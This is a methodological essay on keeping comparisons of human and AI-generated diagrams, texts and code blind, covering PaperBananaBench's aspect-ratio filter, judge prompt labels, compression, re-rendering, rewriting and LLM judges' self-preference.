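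This cancellation doesn't justify keeping the labels, because it happens only when a model's style earns a bonus of exactly the right size. A second model might draw equally good diagrams in a plainer style that earns no bonus. With labels, it would score 33 and the first model 50, although they deserve the same score. Even when the average is right, individual verdicts can be wrong, since some glossy diagrams may win and some plain ones may lose when they shouldn't.

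PaperBanana's overall score of 60.2 corresponds to odds of about 1.5 to 1 in its favor. The judge's prompt included the heading "Human-drawn Diagram". The system may draw better diagrams than people do. The score could also arise if its diagrams were only as good as the human ones, but the judge's taste for them tripled their odds and the heading halved those odds, since 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

A label swap can measure the second of those factors. Measuring the first requires running the judge without labels and having blinded people judge the same pairs. If the judge chose the generated diagram 75% of the time without labels and people chose it 50% of the time, the judge's odds of choosing it would be three times theirs. That factor would reflect defects the judge had overlooked as well as any preference for the style. To separate the two, the builder would have to check the winning diagrams for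 faults.

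## Filtering the benchmark so that shape and format do not reveal the maker

If a feature reveals which side of some pairs is human-made, the simplest remedy is to leave those pairs out. Nobody then has to alter an artefact or trust the judge to ignore the feature, but the results hold only for the pairs that remain. Zhu and colleagues filtered PaperBananaBench by the shape of the human diagrams and lost more than half of them.

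### From 2,000 papers to 292 test cases

Zhu and colleagues drew a random sample of 2,000 from the 5,275 papers at NeurIPS 2025. Software extracted the methodology section, the diagrams and the captions from each PDF. The researchers then narrowed the set in stages:

| Stage | Candidates left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled papers | 2,000 | |
| Papers with a methodology diagram | 1,359 | 68% |
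| Width-to-height ratio from 1.5 to 2.5 | 610 | 45% |
| Human curation | 584 | 96% |
| Test set | 292 | 50% |

A ratio of 1.5 is the shape of a 3:2 photograph, and a diagram with a ratio of 2.5 is two and a half times as wide as it is tall. During curation, annotators corrected the extracted text and rejected diagrams that were too simple, cluttered or abstract. Zhu and colleagues then randomly split the remaining 584 diagrams into a test set and a reference set of equal size. PaperBanana retrieves examples from the reference set when it plans a new diagram.

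The curation also slightly raises the standard the models have to meet, because it removed weak diagrams from the human side only. Even if PaperBanana would have beaten all 26 candidates removed at this stage, its overall score would have been about 61.9 instead of 60.2. The shape filter removed 749 candidates, nearly thirty times as many.

### The two bounds rest on different grounds

Zhu and colleagues write that they capped the width-to-height ratio at 2.5 because the image generators of the time did not support wider formats, and including wider diagrams would bias the comparison "by revealing the human origin of candidates". This reasoning is sound if the benchmark uses each image exactly as the generator returns it, since a diagram 3.5 times as wide as it is tall must then be human-made. But even in January 2026, a benchmark builder willing to edit the images could have got round the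 limit, for example by asking for a diagram with blank space above and below it and trimming that space off.

Zhu and colleagues excluded aspect ratios below 1.5 because methodology diagrams typically need a wide layout to show the flow of a method, not because narrower shapes would reveal origin. The generator behind PaperBanana's best scores could also draw narrower pictures. Remote OpenClaw's *Gemini Image Generation (Nano Banana Pro)*, a third-party guide to that generator, lists ten ratios, including 4:3, 5:4 and 1:1. A human diagram in 4:3 could therefore have been compared with a generated one of the same shape. For their separate set of statistical plots, Zhu and colleagues accepted ratios down to 1.0, with the same upper bound of 2.5.

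Only 45% of the diagrams fall inside the chosen range, so it is also unclear how typical that range is. Zhu and colleagues do not say how many of the other 749 were too narrow and how many too wide. If most were too wide, the filter removed a real origin cue, but if most were too narrow, it discarded hundreds of diagrams that generators could have matched, and wide layouts are less typical than the lower bound implies.

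### What the filter could gain

The paper and its appendices don't compare scores with and without the filter, so its effect on the verdicts is unknown. A rough calculation can show how large that effect might have been.

Suppose that every generated image has a ratio between 1.5 and 2.5, and that the judge knows this. Without the filter, it could pick out the human diagram whenever that diagram fell outside the range, which would happen in 749 of 1,359 pairs, or 55.1%. In the other 44.9% it would have to guess, and would be right half the time:

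$$0.551 + \frac{0.449}{2} \approx 0.776$$

A judge using shape alone would therefore identify the human diagram in about 77.6% of pairs, for a blinding index of 0.55. After filtering, the same judge would identify it in 50% of pairs, which is chance. The same calculation applies to any property that only human work can have. If 30% of the human videos in a benchmark were longer than any model could generate, a judge using length alone would identify the human video in 65% of pairs.

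The first assumption is too strong for narrow diagrams. Zhu and colleagues gave each generated image the supported format closest to the human diagram's ratio, and they could have done the same for ratios below 1.5. Only the diagrams that were too wide would then have stood out.

To turn recognition into a change in the score, let $r$ be the share of pairs in which the judge recognises the human diagram. Let $p$ be the generated diagrams' win rate without recognition, and suppose that it is the same for every shape. Suppose also that recognition multiplies the odds of a win for the generated diagram by $k$. Ignoring ties, the measured win rate is

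$$W = (1-r)\,p + r\,\frac{kp}{1-p+kp}$$

The next table applies this to a system whose diagrams are exactly as good as the human ones ($p$ = 50%):

| Share of the 749 that were too wide | Pairs recognisable by shape | Human diagram identified | Win rate if recognition halves the odds | Win rate if recognition doubles the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55.1% | 77.6% | 40.8 | 59.2 |
| Half | 27.6% | 63.8% | 45.4 | 54.6 |
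| A quarter | 13.8% | 56.9% | 47.7 | 52.3 |

Halving the odds is a slightly smaller effect than true labels had in Haverals and Martin's experiment with the Queneau stories. An unusual shape is a weaker hint than a label, so the real effect is probably smaller. But in the table's worst case, a system that deserved PaperBanana's 60.2 would score about 51, and a reader would conclude that it was only as good as human illustrators.

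One reason to doubt that PaperBananaBench achieved this gain is that its prompt labels one diagram as human-drawn and the other as model-generated, so the judge doesn't need to infer the maker from the shape. The filter may therefore make no difference unless the labels are also removed.

Shape remains an origin cue within the filtered range. Nano-Banana-Pro's images in that range come in three formats, 3:2, 16:9 and 21:9 (ratios of about 1.5, 1.78 and 2.33), while human diagrams can have any ratio from 1.5 to 2.5. A program that reads only the width and height of each file could identify nearly every human diagram by checking which of the two images does not match one of those three formats.

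A judge that looks at pictures may not notice such differences, but some are fairly large. A human diagram with a ratio of 2.05 is paired with a 16:9 image and is about 15% wider than that image at the same height. A diagram with a ratio of 2.7, which the filter excludes, would be about 16% wider than its 21:9 counterpart. So the filter keeps some pairs that differ in shape about as much as pairs it removes. The cue is stronger for generators that offer fewer formats. If a generator offered nothing wider than 3:2, some human diagrams in the benchmark would be two-thirds wider than its images at the same height.

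Recognition depends on how much the two diagrams in a pair differ in shape, and limiting the human diagram's aspect ratio controls that difference only roughly. A builder can measure how large a difference the judge notices by running the guessing test on pairs and grouping the results by the size of the difference.

### What the filter costs

After the aspect-ratio filter, PaperBananaBench represents 45% of the diagrams that met the other conditions. Collecting more papers would make the benchmark larger without adding other shapes. At the same rate, all 5,275 NeurIPS papers would have yielded about 1,600 diagrams, all with aspect ratios between 1.5 and 2.5.

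The scores therefore say nothing direct about the other 55%. PaperBanana's 60.2 is above the human level of 50, but whether the same holds for methodology diagrams in general depends on how it would do on the excluded ones. Weighting the two groups by their size, its average over all 1,359 would fall below 50 if it scored less than about 41.7 on the diagrams outside the range:

$$0.449 \times 60.2 + 0.551 \times 41.7 \approx 50$$

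A drop of that size is possible, though there is no particular evidence for it. Very wide diagrams often contain long chains of steps, and PaperBanana's most common errors are in the connections between parts, but a narrow diagram may show a single component, which could be easier to draw.

PaperBanana's scores vary a good deal by subject, even among diagrams that passed the shape filter. It scored 69.9 on agents and reasoning, 58.8 on science and applications, 57.0 on generative models and learning, and 52.1 on vision and perception. If vision papers tend to have unusually wide or narrow figures, the filter will have reduced their share and raised the overall score. The effect would probably be modest, since changing a tenth of the benchmark from agent diagrams to vision diagrams would lower the overall score by about 1.8 points. Zhu and colleagues classified the diagrams by subject only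 after filtering by shape, so they don't compare the mix before and after.

The filter also affected PaperBanana, the system under test. PaperBanana takes its examples from the reference set, and Zhu and colleagues had a model summarise the whole set into a style guide. The examples and the guide therefore come from diagrams with the same range of shapes as the test set. Anyone testing PaperBanana on tall or very wide diagrams would need to add some to the reference set first, or the system would have no suitable examples.

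A benchmark builder can reduce these problems by reporting what the filter removed, especially the number of items on each side of the range and the mix of categories before and after filtering. Readers can then judge whether the excluded diagrams are a few unusual cases or a large part of ordinary practice. Here, the filter excluded more than half of the candidates, and even the authors favour wide figures. They had PaperBanana draw the overview diagram in their own paper at 21:9, the widest format they used.

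### Why the bounds go out of date

The upper bound reflects the generators available at one point in time. In February 2026, the month after *PaperBanana* appeared, Google's documentation page *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* listed 1:4, 4:1, 1:8 and 8:1 as new formats for the generator, also called Nano Banana 2. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2* describes a model version dated 21 April 2026 that accepts flexible image sizes. By December 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* allowed any ratio from 1:3 to 3:1, provided both dimensions were multiples of 16 pixels.

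The table shows the closest shape that three generators can offer for a human diagram, and how much the two shapes differ:

| Generator | Widest format | Match for a ratio of 2.7 | Match for a ratio of 3.0 | Match for a ratio of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-Banana-Pro | 21:9 | 2.33 (16% off) | 2.33 (29% off) | 2.33 (50% off) |
| Nano Banana 2 | 8:1 | 2.33 (16% off) | 2.33 (29% off) | 4.0 (14% off) |
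| GPT-Image-2.6 | 3:1 | 2.7 (exact) | 3.0 (exact) | 3.0 (17% off) |

An aspect ratio of 2.7 no longer shows that a human made a diagram, so the original reason for excluding such diagrams is gone. But no single new bound suits every generator. GPT-Image-2.6 can match any ratio up to 3:1. Nano Banana 2 can produce much wider images but none between 21:9 and 4:1, so human-made diagrams near 3:1 would still stand out beside its images.

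Rules about file type can become outdated. PaperBanana's diagrams were all bitmaps, so a vector file beside one of them would have suggested a human illustrator. GPT-Image-2.6 can return SVG files, a common vector format, so a vector file is now weaker evidence of a human maker.

If a builder changes the bound to admit wider diagrams, new scores are no longer comparable with old ones, and older generators will be at a disadvantage on the added diagrams. To address this, the builder can keep the original 292 diagrams as a fixed core and report results for wider and narrower diagrams separately. The builder should also store each diagram's ratio and each generator's formats, so that anyone can recalculate which pairs match.

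With the new formats, researchers can also measure the effect that Zhu and colleagues assumed. They could collect human diagrams with ratios from 2.5 to 3.0 and have GPT-Image-2.6 draw each one twice, at the human diagram's own ratio and at 21:9. An automated judge would then compare each version with the human diagram, without labels. If the 21:9 versions did worse, the cause might be the mismatch in shape or poorer drawing in that format. Having the judge also rate each generated image alone would help separate the two explanations.

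### Quality checks in CraftBench

*CRAFTER* (2026) introduces CraftBench, a benchmark of 279 scientific figures that took a different approach. It contains 140 academic figures, 109 conference posters and 30 infographics from a research blog. Candidates had to pass seven checks, none of which limits their shape:

1. The caption has to contain suitable keywords, such as "overview" or "pipeline".
2. A vision-language model has to classify the picture as a diagram or a similar illustration.
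3. The figure has to be complex enough, with at least eight named components.
4. Most of the claims written about the figure have to match what it shows.
5. A model looks for cropping faults, watermarks, low resolution and mismatched captions.
6. A stricter pass discards any complaint that does not point to a specific region of the picture with high confidence.
7. People inspect every figure that still has a complaint against it.

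The fifth check is meant to ensure quality, but it can also remove origin cues. Software that extracts a figure from a PDF may clip a label or include a strip of the surrounding text. Generated images don't go through this extraction, so a clipped edge suggests that a human made the figure. Clipping also makes the figure look worse through no fault of the illustrator. Low resolution can have the same two effects if the collector saved a small copy of a large poster. Removing such figures makes the comparison fairer even if the judge never considers who made them. PaperBananaBench also takes its human diagrams from PDFs, and Zhu and colleagues describe no separate check for cropping.

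The third check could bias the comparison against the models, because it keeps only human figures that a vision-language model scores highly for richness of design. The judge is likely to favour these figures if it scores design in a similar way. As in PaperBananaBench, the generated figures are not filtered this way.

The researchers collected posters from NeurIPS, CVPR and ICLR, but none of the NeurIPS posters passed these checks. CraftBench's poster results therefore come only from CVPR and ICLR.

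Unusual shapes may matter less in CraftBench, because its judge rates each image alone, without seeing that one is wider than its counterpart, and a program then compares the totals. The judge could still recognise a shape that no generator produces. That could affect its rating, because the prompt tells it to look for the typical flaws of AI-generated figures.

Filtering the human-made work cannot remove a cue that every generated image has. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* states that all images from its models include a SynthID watermark, a hidden signal that identifies them as AI-generated. A builder who dropped every pair with that watermark would have no pairs left for those models. The same is true of a glossy style that appears in all of a generator's work. Filtering suits cues that appear in only some pairs, and it removes less of the benchmark when fewer pairs have them.

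### Matching the pairs instead

If the generator accepts custom sizes, the best way to match shapes is to generate each image at the aspect ratio of its human counterpart. No human diagram within the generator's limits then has to be removed. At a height of 640 pixels, GPT-Image-2.6 can adjust the width in steps of 16 pixels. Each step changes the ratio by 0.025, so the remaining difference is too small to see. A program could still detect that the generated images' dimensions are multiples of 16, unless the human images' dimensions are too.

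This method gives the generator a small hint about the human diagram, since a ratio of 2.8 suggests a long row of steps and a square suggests a compact arrangement. The hint seems fair, because an author who needs a figure usually knows how much space it has to fill. To treat all systems alike, the builder can state the ratio in every request, even to systems that draw with code and can produce any shape.

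For generators with fixed formats, a builder can use matched sampling, which keeps only pairs whose two sides are similar in some property. For example, a rule might keep a pair if the human diagram's aspect ratio is within 5% of a format the generator supports. Unlike a filter that accepts any ratio from 1.5 to 2.5, this rule removes mismatched pairs inside that range and keeps well-matched pairs outside it, such as those with human diagrams close to 4:3.

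The rule can remove many diagrams, though. With Nano-Banana-Pro's three formats, a 5% tolerance covers ratios of 1.50 to 1.58, 1.69 to 1.87 and 2.22 to 2.45, or about 49% of the range. If the human ratios were spread evenly, only about 285 of the 584 diagrams would remain before the builder added any narrower ones. Each generator would also have its own set of surviving pairs, but a leaderboard has to compare all generators on the same set. The builder could keep only the pairs that every generator can match, but then each new generator with unusual formats would shrink the benchmark for all the others.

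Research on image detectors can discard a much larger share of its data. To make an unbiased version of GenImage for their tests, Guillaro and colleagues compressed the generated images at a quality close to that of the photographs and used 5,000 of the original 1.3 million images of each kind. That is less than half a percent, but it is still enough to test a detector. Keeping the same proportion of PaperBananaBench's 1,359 candidates would leave five diagrams.

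Format is not the only thing that can differ between the two sides of a dataset. If the photographs show mostly animals and the generated images mostly people, a detector can learn the subject instead of the signs of generation. Guillaro and colleagues compare several ways to match the content:

- **By class.** The generator draws the same kind of object as the photograph shows, such as a dog.
- **By description.** It draws from a written description of the photograph.
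- **By reconstruction.** Part of an image generator encodes the photograph and decodes it again, which leaves its content almost unchanged.
- **By self-conditioning.** The generator makes a new version from the photograph itself, going through its full generation process.

They trained the same detector on pairs matched in the last three ways and tested it on images from newer generators and social networks. With a fixed threshold for calling an image generated, average accuracy was 61.9% after training on pairs matched by description, 80.7% with reconstructions and 81.4% with self-conditioned images. The AUC, which measures how well the detector ranks generated images above real ones regardless of threshold, rose only from 0.935 to 0.946 and 0.947. The detector trained on pairs matched by description already ranked new images well, so closer matching mainly corrected where it drew the line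 between real and generated.

Matching can also restrict which human work a benchmark includes. Guillaro and colleagues discuss FakeInversion, a dataset built by using reverse image search to find real images similar to generated ones. The real images match the generated ones in both theme and style, but they note that the dataset does not represent real images from after 2021.

A benchmark that measures quality can use only the looser kinds of content matching. PaperBananaBench matches by description: the generator works from the text and caption that accompany the human diagram. If it worked from the diagram itself, it would not have to decide what to include and how to arrange it, and those decisions are much of what the benchmark tests.

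Closer matching is still useful as a side experiment, and *PaperBanana* includes a similar one. Zhu and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro suggest up to ten style improvements to each human diagram in the test set, and Nano-Banana-Pro made the changes. On aesthetics, the judge preferred the revised diagram in 56.2% of cases, preferred the original in 37.0% and called a tie in 6.8%, for a win rate of 59.6. PaperBanana's own drawings scored 72.1 on the same criterion.

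The revised diagrams started from the human ones, so better decisions about what to show are unlikely to explain their advantage. The revision may have made them look better, or the judge may favor a machine-made finish. Gemini-3-Pro also judged changes that it had proposed itself. Having people compare the same 292 pairs without knowing which diagrams were revised could show how much of the 59.6 reflects a real improvement.

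## Altering the artefacts so that both sides look alike

Normalisation means altering the artefacts so that both sides share a format or a style. It is an alternative to filtering, which cannot remove a cue that runs through all of a generator's work. Normalisation keeps every pair in the benchmark, but the judge no longer sees exactly what the person or the model produced. The alteration can also leave its own traces or damage the work.

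The table orders the methods by how far they reach into the artefact:

| Method | Cue it removes | Cue it leaves or creates | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip metadata and filenames | Names, dates and software recorded with the file | Everything visible, and any watermark in the pixels | Almost nothing |
| Re-encode to one file type and quality | PNG on one side, JPEG on the other | Double compression of files that were already JPEGs | Small lettering, at low quality settings |
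| Scale or pad to one canvas | Pixel dimensions | Blank bars, lettering of different sizes | Legibility of wide or dense figures |
| Re-render in one template or font | Typeface, layout habits, vector against bitmap | What the maker chose to include | Design, where design is part of the task |
| Rewrite text in one style | Word choice, punctuation, tone | Ideas, length, level of detail | Precision, voice and sometimes facts |

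### Files and canvases

Stripping metadata takes almost no effort, but some photographs store their orientation there, so whoever prepares the comparison should rotate the picture before deleting the metadata.

Compressing every image at one quality setting does not make the two sides alike if only one side was already compressed, because a JPEG compressed twice differs from one compressed once. In GenImage, the photographs were already JPEGs and the generated images were not, so this step would leave the photographs compressed twice and the generated images once. Grommelt and colleagues make the same objection to random compression, a common training technique, which only makes the two sides' quality levels overlap more.

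To solve this, they selected photographs that already had JPEG quality 96, left them untouched, and compressed an equal number of generated images at 96, so that every training image had been compressed once at the same setting. On test images compressed at quality 95, detectors trained this way averaged 67.2% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for detectors trained on the original files.

Nobody can undo lossy compression, so the less compressed side has to be compressed to match the other. Avoiding compression from the start is better. Guillaro and colleagues tested detectors on Synthbuster, a dataset that keeps both photographs and generated images in raw format. Someone building a comparison from diagrams in PDFs can often do something similar, because many of those diagrams are vector drawings that software can render directly to a lossless file.

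CraftBench, the figure benchmark introduced in *CRAFTER*, sends every image to its judge as a JPEG. This hides the original file type, although a poster that the collectors downloaded as a JPEG is compressed twice and a generated PNG only once. That faint trace probably matters little compared with the judge's prompt, which states that one figure is human-made and the other AI-generated, and so invites the judge to work out which is which. Using the same file type therefore does little to keep the comparison blind.

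To equalise size as well as compression, Grommelt and colleagues discarded photographs with any side outside the range of 450 to 550 pixels and paired the rest with generated images of 512×512. They cut a 450-pixel square from the centre of each image and shrank it to 224 pixels, so that every image had the same resampling traces. Cropping leaves a cue in photographs, because a fixed-size crop shows less of the scene in a larger picture. Diagrams can't be cropped this way because they need all their parts.

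Guillaro and colleagues avoid resizing because it removes the faint traces that generation leaves in the pixels. A benchmark builder wants to remove those traces, since they are a cue to origin and have no value to a reader. Shrinking both figures to the size at which they would appear in print does this with little loss, as long as the smallest lettering stays legible. Both originals should be larger than the target size, or the software will shrink one and enlarge the other.

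Padding can make a small difference in shape more obvious. Suppose a builder places every figure on a canvas of 1600×900 pixels. A generated 16:9 image fills the canvas, but a human diagram with a width-to-height ratio of 2.05 is 780 pixels high at that width, so it gets a blank bar of 60 pixels above and below. If only human diagrams have bars, the bars identify them. On a square canvas 1600 pixels wide, the generated image has bars of 350 pixels and the human diagram has bars of 410, a difference that is harder to see. Random margins around every figure would hide the difference better but shrink the lettering. The bars should match each figure's background, since white bars around a cream-coloured diagram show where it ends.

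### One template or one font

A code formatter gives two programs the same indentation, line breaks and quotation marks without changing what they do. Removing the comments makes the programs look even more alike, but it makes a program meant for a student worse. Reports can likewise share a document template if layout isn't part of the task.

Diagrams are harder to re-render. *CRAFTER* also introduces CraftEditor, a tool that converts a bitmap figure into an editable SVG file. A script could then set every label in the same font. Three vision-language models rated its conversions of 80 generated figures for fidelity to the original, giving them 8.04 out of 10 overall and 7.61 for text. At $0.85 per figure, converting both sides of PaperBananaBench's 292 pairs would cost only about $500. But the text score suggests that some labels come out wrong, and the judge would count those errors against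 whoever made the figure. All 80 test figures came from one generation system, so the tool might do better or worse on human diagrams.

Re-rendering every figure in the same font and palette would remove much of what an aesthetics criterion is supposed to measure. Since PaperBananaBench returns a separate verdict for each criterion, a builder could show the judge the re-rendered figures when it assesses faithfulness and the originals when it assesses aesthetics.

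### Having an outside model rewrite both answers

*Beyond the Surface* tested rewriting on pairs of answers to everyday requests. DeepSeek-V3, which had written neither answer, rewrote both in an "attractive" style and, in another run, a humorous one. The measure of self-preference was the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate that a group of other models gave them:

| Judge | New style | Self-preference before (points) | After (points) |
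|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Rewriting removed between 30% and 61% of the measured bias. To check that rewriting preserved the content, the researchers turned one model's answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and plotted them before and after. The two sets of points largely overlapped. This is weak evidence that any single answer kept its meaning, because a rewrite can drop a "not" or a number and barely change the embedding. A strong rewriter may also improve clumsy prose in the weaker answer, which would reduce a real difference in quality along with the bias.

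### Changing two words, or paraphrasing the rival

Mahbub and Feng tried two ways of hiding who wrote an answer, using the reading questions from their study of self-preference. They focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. They call it harmful self-preference when the judge chooses its own answer in such a pair.

In the first experiment, they replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges, picked words that carried some meaning and did not appear in the question. The idea came from research on detectors, some of which identify a model's text by how sharply its predictability shifts when a few words change.

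Self-recognition fell, most clearly in the stronger models, and all the judges became more likely to choose the correct rival answer. Four further judges showed the same pattern:

| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer is wrong (%) | Recognition of its own answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8 → 33.5 | 8.3 → 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8 → 32.2 | 67.0 → 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3 → 31.4 | 76.2 → 72.9 |
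| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 → 63.9 | 46.2 → 42.8 |

Reduced recognition may not fully explain the improvement, because Mistral-Small improved the most even though it rarely recognised its own answers before the change. The new words may also have made the answer less familiar to the judge, which could make it less appealing whether or not the judge recognised it as its own.

A judge that simply chooses its own answer less often will be more accurate where that answer is wrong and less accurate where it is right. Mahbub and Feng therefore made the same replacements in pairs where the judge's own answer was correct. Across both kinds of pair, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, most for Llama-3.1-8B (5.4 points). It fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the models with marked harmful self-preference.

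The replacements might also have worked by making the answers worse. Mahbub and Feng checked this in three ways:

- They gave the same altered pairs to judges that had written neither answer. Those judges' preferences moved much less than the preferences of judges assessing their own work.
- They had o3, an OpenAI model, compare the versions, and it found little effect on quality.
- They hired 30 people to compare 500 answers with their altered versions, in random order and without knowing which was which. Five people judged each pair, and their 2,500 judgements showed no detectable difference in quality.

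With that many judgements, the margin of error is about 2 points if the judgements are independent, and somewhat more if people judging the same pair tend to agree. That is small enough that a large loss of quality would have shown up.

In the second experiment, the judge paraphrased the rival's answer so that both answers would read like its own work. Self-recognition and harmful self-preference both rose, although the paraphrasing should have removed the bias if style alone caused it.

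Mahbub and Feng attribute the result to shared belief. The two answers still defended different options, and with no difference in style between them, the judge favoured the one it agreed with.

Mahbub and Feng set belief against style by pairing the judge's wrong option with reasoning by the rival, and the rival's correct option with reasoning by the judge. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the correct option, while the two weaker ones kept their original choice more often. They conclude that, in stronger models, a familiar style can outweigh belief. The stronger models may instead have been responding to better reasoning, if they argued for the correct option better than the rival did.

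The paraphrasing result has a similar weakness, because the human annotators checked only the two-word replacements. A paraphrase that weakened the rival's argument would also have increased harmful self-preference. The bias rose here when the judge rewrote only the rival's answer, whereas in *Beyond the Surface* it fell when an outside model moved both answers away from their original styles. The tasks also differed, and everyday requests give a judge less to disagree with than questions with one right option. Until a study separates these factors, a builder should not use the judge to rewrite answers.

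Beliefs shared by a model judge and the model whose work it is judging also limit how far normalisation can reduce bias in comparisons with human work. This problem is greatest for essays, reviews and research proposals, where the judge may agree with another model's opinions more than with a person's. It is smaller for two diagrams drawn from the same text, because there is less to disagree about.

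Code is useful here because a program can check whether an alteration changed what it does. Mahbub and Feng had Qwen3-Coder restyle Python solutions, for example by turning a loop into a more compact expression, and discarded the 2% whose output changed. They tested two Llama judges against six rival models. When the judge's own program was wrong, the judge's accuracy rose in eight of the twelve combinations and stayed the same in the other four. Recognition fell in only seven and rose in two. Some of these results rest on very few programs, so the consistent direction of the accuracy changes is better evidence than the size of any one change.

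### Research ideas in one voice

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known comparison of human and AI work to use style normalisation, and it predates most of these experiments. It compared 49 ideas by researchers in natural language processing with 49 from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two sets covered the same topics in the same proportions. A third set contained AI ideas that Si had selected by hand.

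All the writers followed one template, with fields such as the motivation, the proposed method and a fallback plan. A language model, instructed to change only wording and formatting, then edited every idea into the template's style. The first author read each edited human proposal to confirm that its content was preserved. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

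The editing left at least one strong cue, the length of the ideas. The human ideas averaged 902 words and the AI ideas 1,186, and an editor that isn't allowed to add or drop details can't close a gap that large. If the lengths are normally distributed with the reported spread, guessing that the longer idea in a human-AI pair is the AI's would be right about 80% of the time. The experts evidently didn't use this cue, but an automated judge might.

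The instructions also show how easily normalisation can change content. They required the editor to replace any version of Claude with Claude 3.5 and any version of LLaMA with LLaMA 3. This removed a clue to when the writer's knowledge ended, but it changed which models the proposed experiment would use.

Expert reviewers, who did not know the source, rated the AI ideas higher for novelty, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84. Later work gave reasons to doubt that these were better ideas. In the follow-up by Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea from the first study, spending 103 hours on average. They wrote up the results as short papers in a standard conference format, and 58 experts reviewed the papers blind. The table shows how the average scores, again out of 10, changed:

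| Criterion | Human ideas: before → after | AI ideas: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every criterion. They ended up lower, although with 43 projects that final difference was not statistically significant. People had now written up both kinds of idea in full, which equalises style more thoroughly than light editing does. But the reviewers also had experimental results for the first time, and those probably explain much of the change. Equalising style in the first study could keep reviewers from reacting to AI prose without helping them foresee that a method would fail.

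Hiding who wrote a proposal also does not help reviewers spot borrowed ideas. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search specifically for existing work that resembled 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts found that 24% paraphrased earlier work or borrowed heavily from it.

### What survives a rewrite

How well rewriting hides the source depends on what the judge looks for. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) summarised human and AI research ideas and then paraphrased them repeatedly, over five stages in all. Classifiers distinguished the sources less accurately as the paraphrasing continued.

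*IdeaLens* (2026) shows that a model's rewrite can make all the prose look machine-made while the choice of ideas still indicates whether a human or a model wrote the original. The researchers reduced 1,000 documents, half of them written by humans, to outlines and paraphrased the outlines. Fewer than 1% of the five-word sequences in a paraphrase also appeared in the original document. Pangram 4, a detector that responds largely to wording, labelled almost every paraphrased human document as AI. The researchers' own detector, which is based on ideas, still separated the two groups. A builder should usually leave the choice of ideas unaltered, since choosing what to say is part of the work.

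Rewriting both sides with a model creates a problem similar to double JPEG compression, because the human text has then been through a model once and the AI text twice. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, shows this difference by keeping four versions of each item: the human text, the same text after a model has rewritten it, a text the model wrote directly, and that text after a second pass through the same model. A builder can use the same design to test a judge. If the judge's score changes a lot when the human text is rewritten but hardly changes for the AI text, the rewriting has mostly altered the human side.

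### A test for damage

If a score changes after rewriting, the rewriting may have removed a bias or harmed the work. To find out which, a benchmark builder can have blinded raters compare each original with its altered version, in random order and with ties allowed. Mahbub and Feng's human study is a good model, but a benchmark needs separate results for human-made and AI-generated work, because rewriting that harms one more than the other creates a new bias.

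Here is an example with invented numbers for 100 artefacts on each side:

| | Original preferred | Tie | Altered version preferred | Score of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human work | 50 | 35 | 15 | 67.5 |
| AI work | 30 | 45 | 25 | 52.5 |

The alteration made the human work worse but barely affected the AI work. The odds in favour of the original over the altered version are 67.5 to 32.5, or about 2.08, for the human work and about 1.11 for the AI work. If these effects combine by multiplying odds, an AI artefact that deserved to tie with its human counterpart would have odds of 2.08 / 1.11 ≈ 1.9 of winning, so the alteration alone would raise its win rate from 50% to about 65%. Equal damage to both sides would cancel in this calculation, but it could still hide real differences between the artefacts.

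An automated judge can run the test more cheaply, but it must be neither the benchmark's judge nor the model that did the rewriting. Even a separate model may share the general bias towards machine-made style, and would then rate a human text as improved when the rewriting had damaged it.

Some damage is easier to find by checking directly than by asking people which version they prefer. A script can run a program's tests, or compare the numbers and names in two versions of a report or the labels in two versions of a diagram. A person then needs to inspect only the differences. These checks catch a changed figure that a reader comparing two fluent paragraphs would miss, but they cannot detect whether an explanation has become harder to follow.

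### Choosing between filtering and altering

A builder should alter the artefacts when the intended user would not miss the cue and the altered versions pass the damage test on both sides. If the altered versions fail that test and the cue appears in only a few pairs, filtering out those pairs is better. If the cue appears in most pairs, the builder should instead leave the work as it is, measure the cue's effect and adjust the scores statistically.

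File type is easy to equalise in PaperBananaBench by rendering every figure to the same lossless format. A few diagrams are too wide for any generator under test, and these are better left out than squeezed or padded. The glossy finish is better kept, because it runs through much of the generated work and is part of what the aesthetics criterion measures. Removing it would mean scoring different diagrams from the ones the system produced.

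## Writing the judge's instructions and scoring its verdicts

PaperBananaBench's shape filter removed more than half of the candidate diagrams so that shape would not reveal which diagram was human-drawn, but the judge's instructions label it anyway. Zhu and colleagues publish four prompts, one for each criterion. Each lists the diagrams as "Human-drawn Diagram (Human)" and "Model-generated Diagram (Model)", in that order. The judge answers "Human", "Model", "Both are good" or "Both are bad".

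Deleting the two headings would not make the judge blind, because the same labels appear in the description of its role, the decision criteria and the required output. Before naming a winner on faithfulness, for example, the judge has to write one passage that starts "Faithfulness of Human" and another that starts "Faithfulness of Model", so it repeats the labels in its own reasoning. Nobody seems to have tested whether this repetition strengthens the labels' effect. Writing out the reasoning first might weaken the effect, since one reviewer in Leysen and colleagues' study penalised AI authorship much less when it wrote a review before giving its rating.

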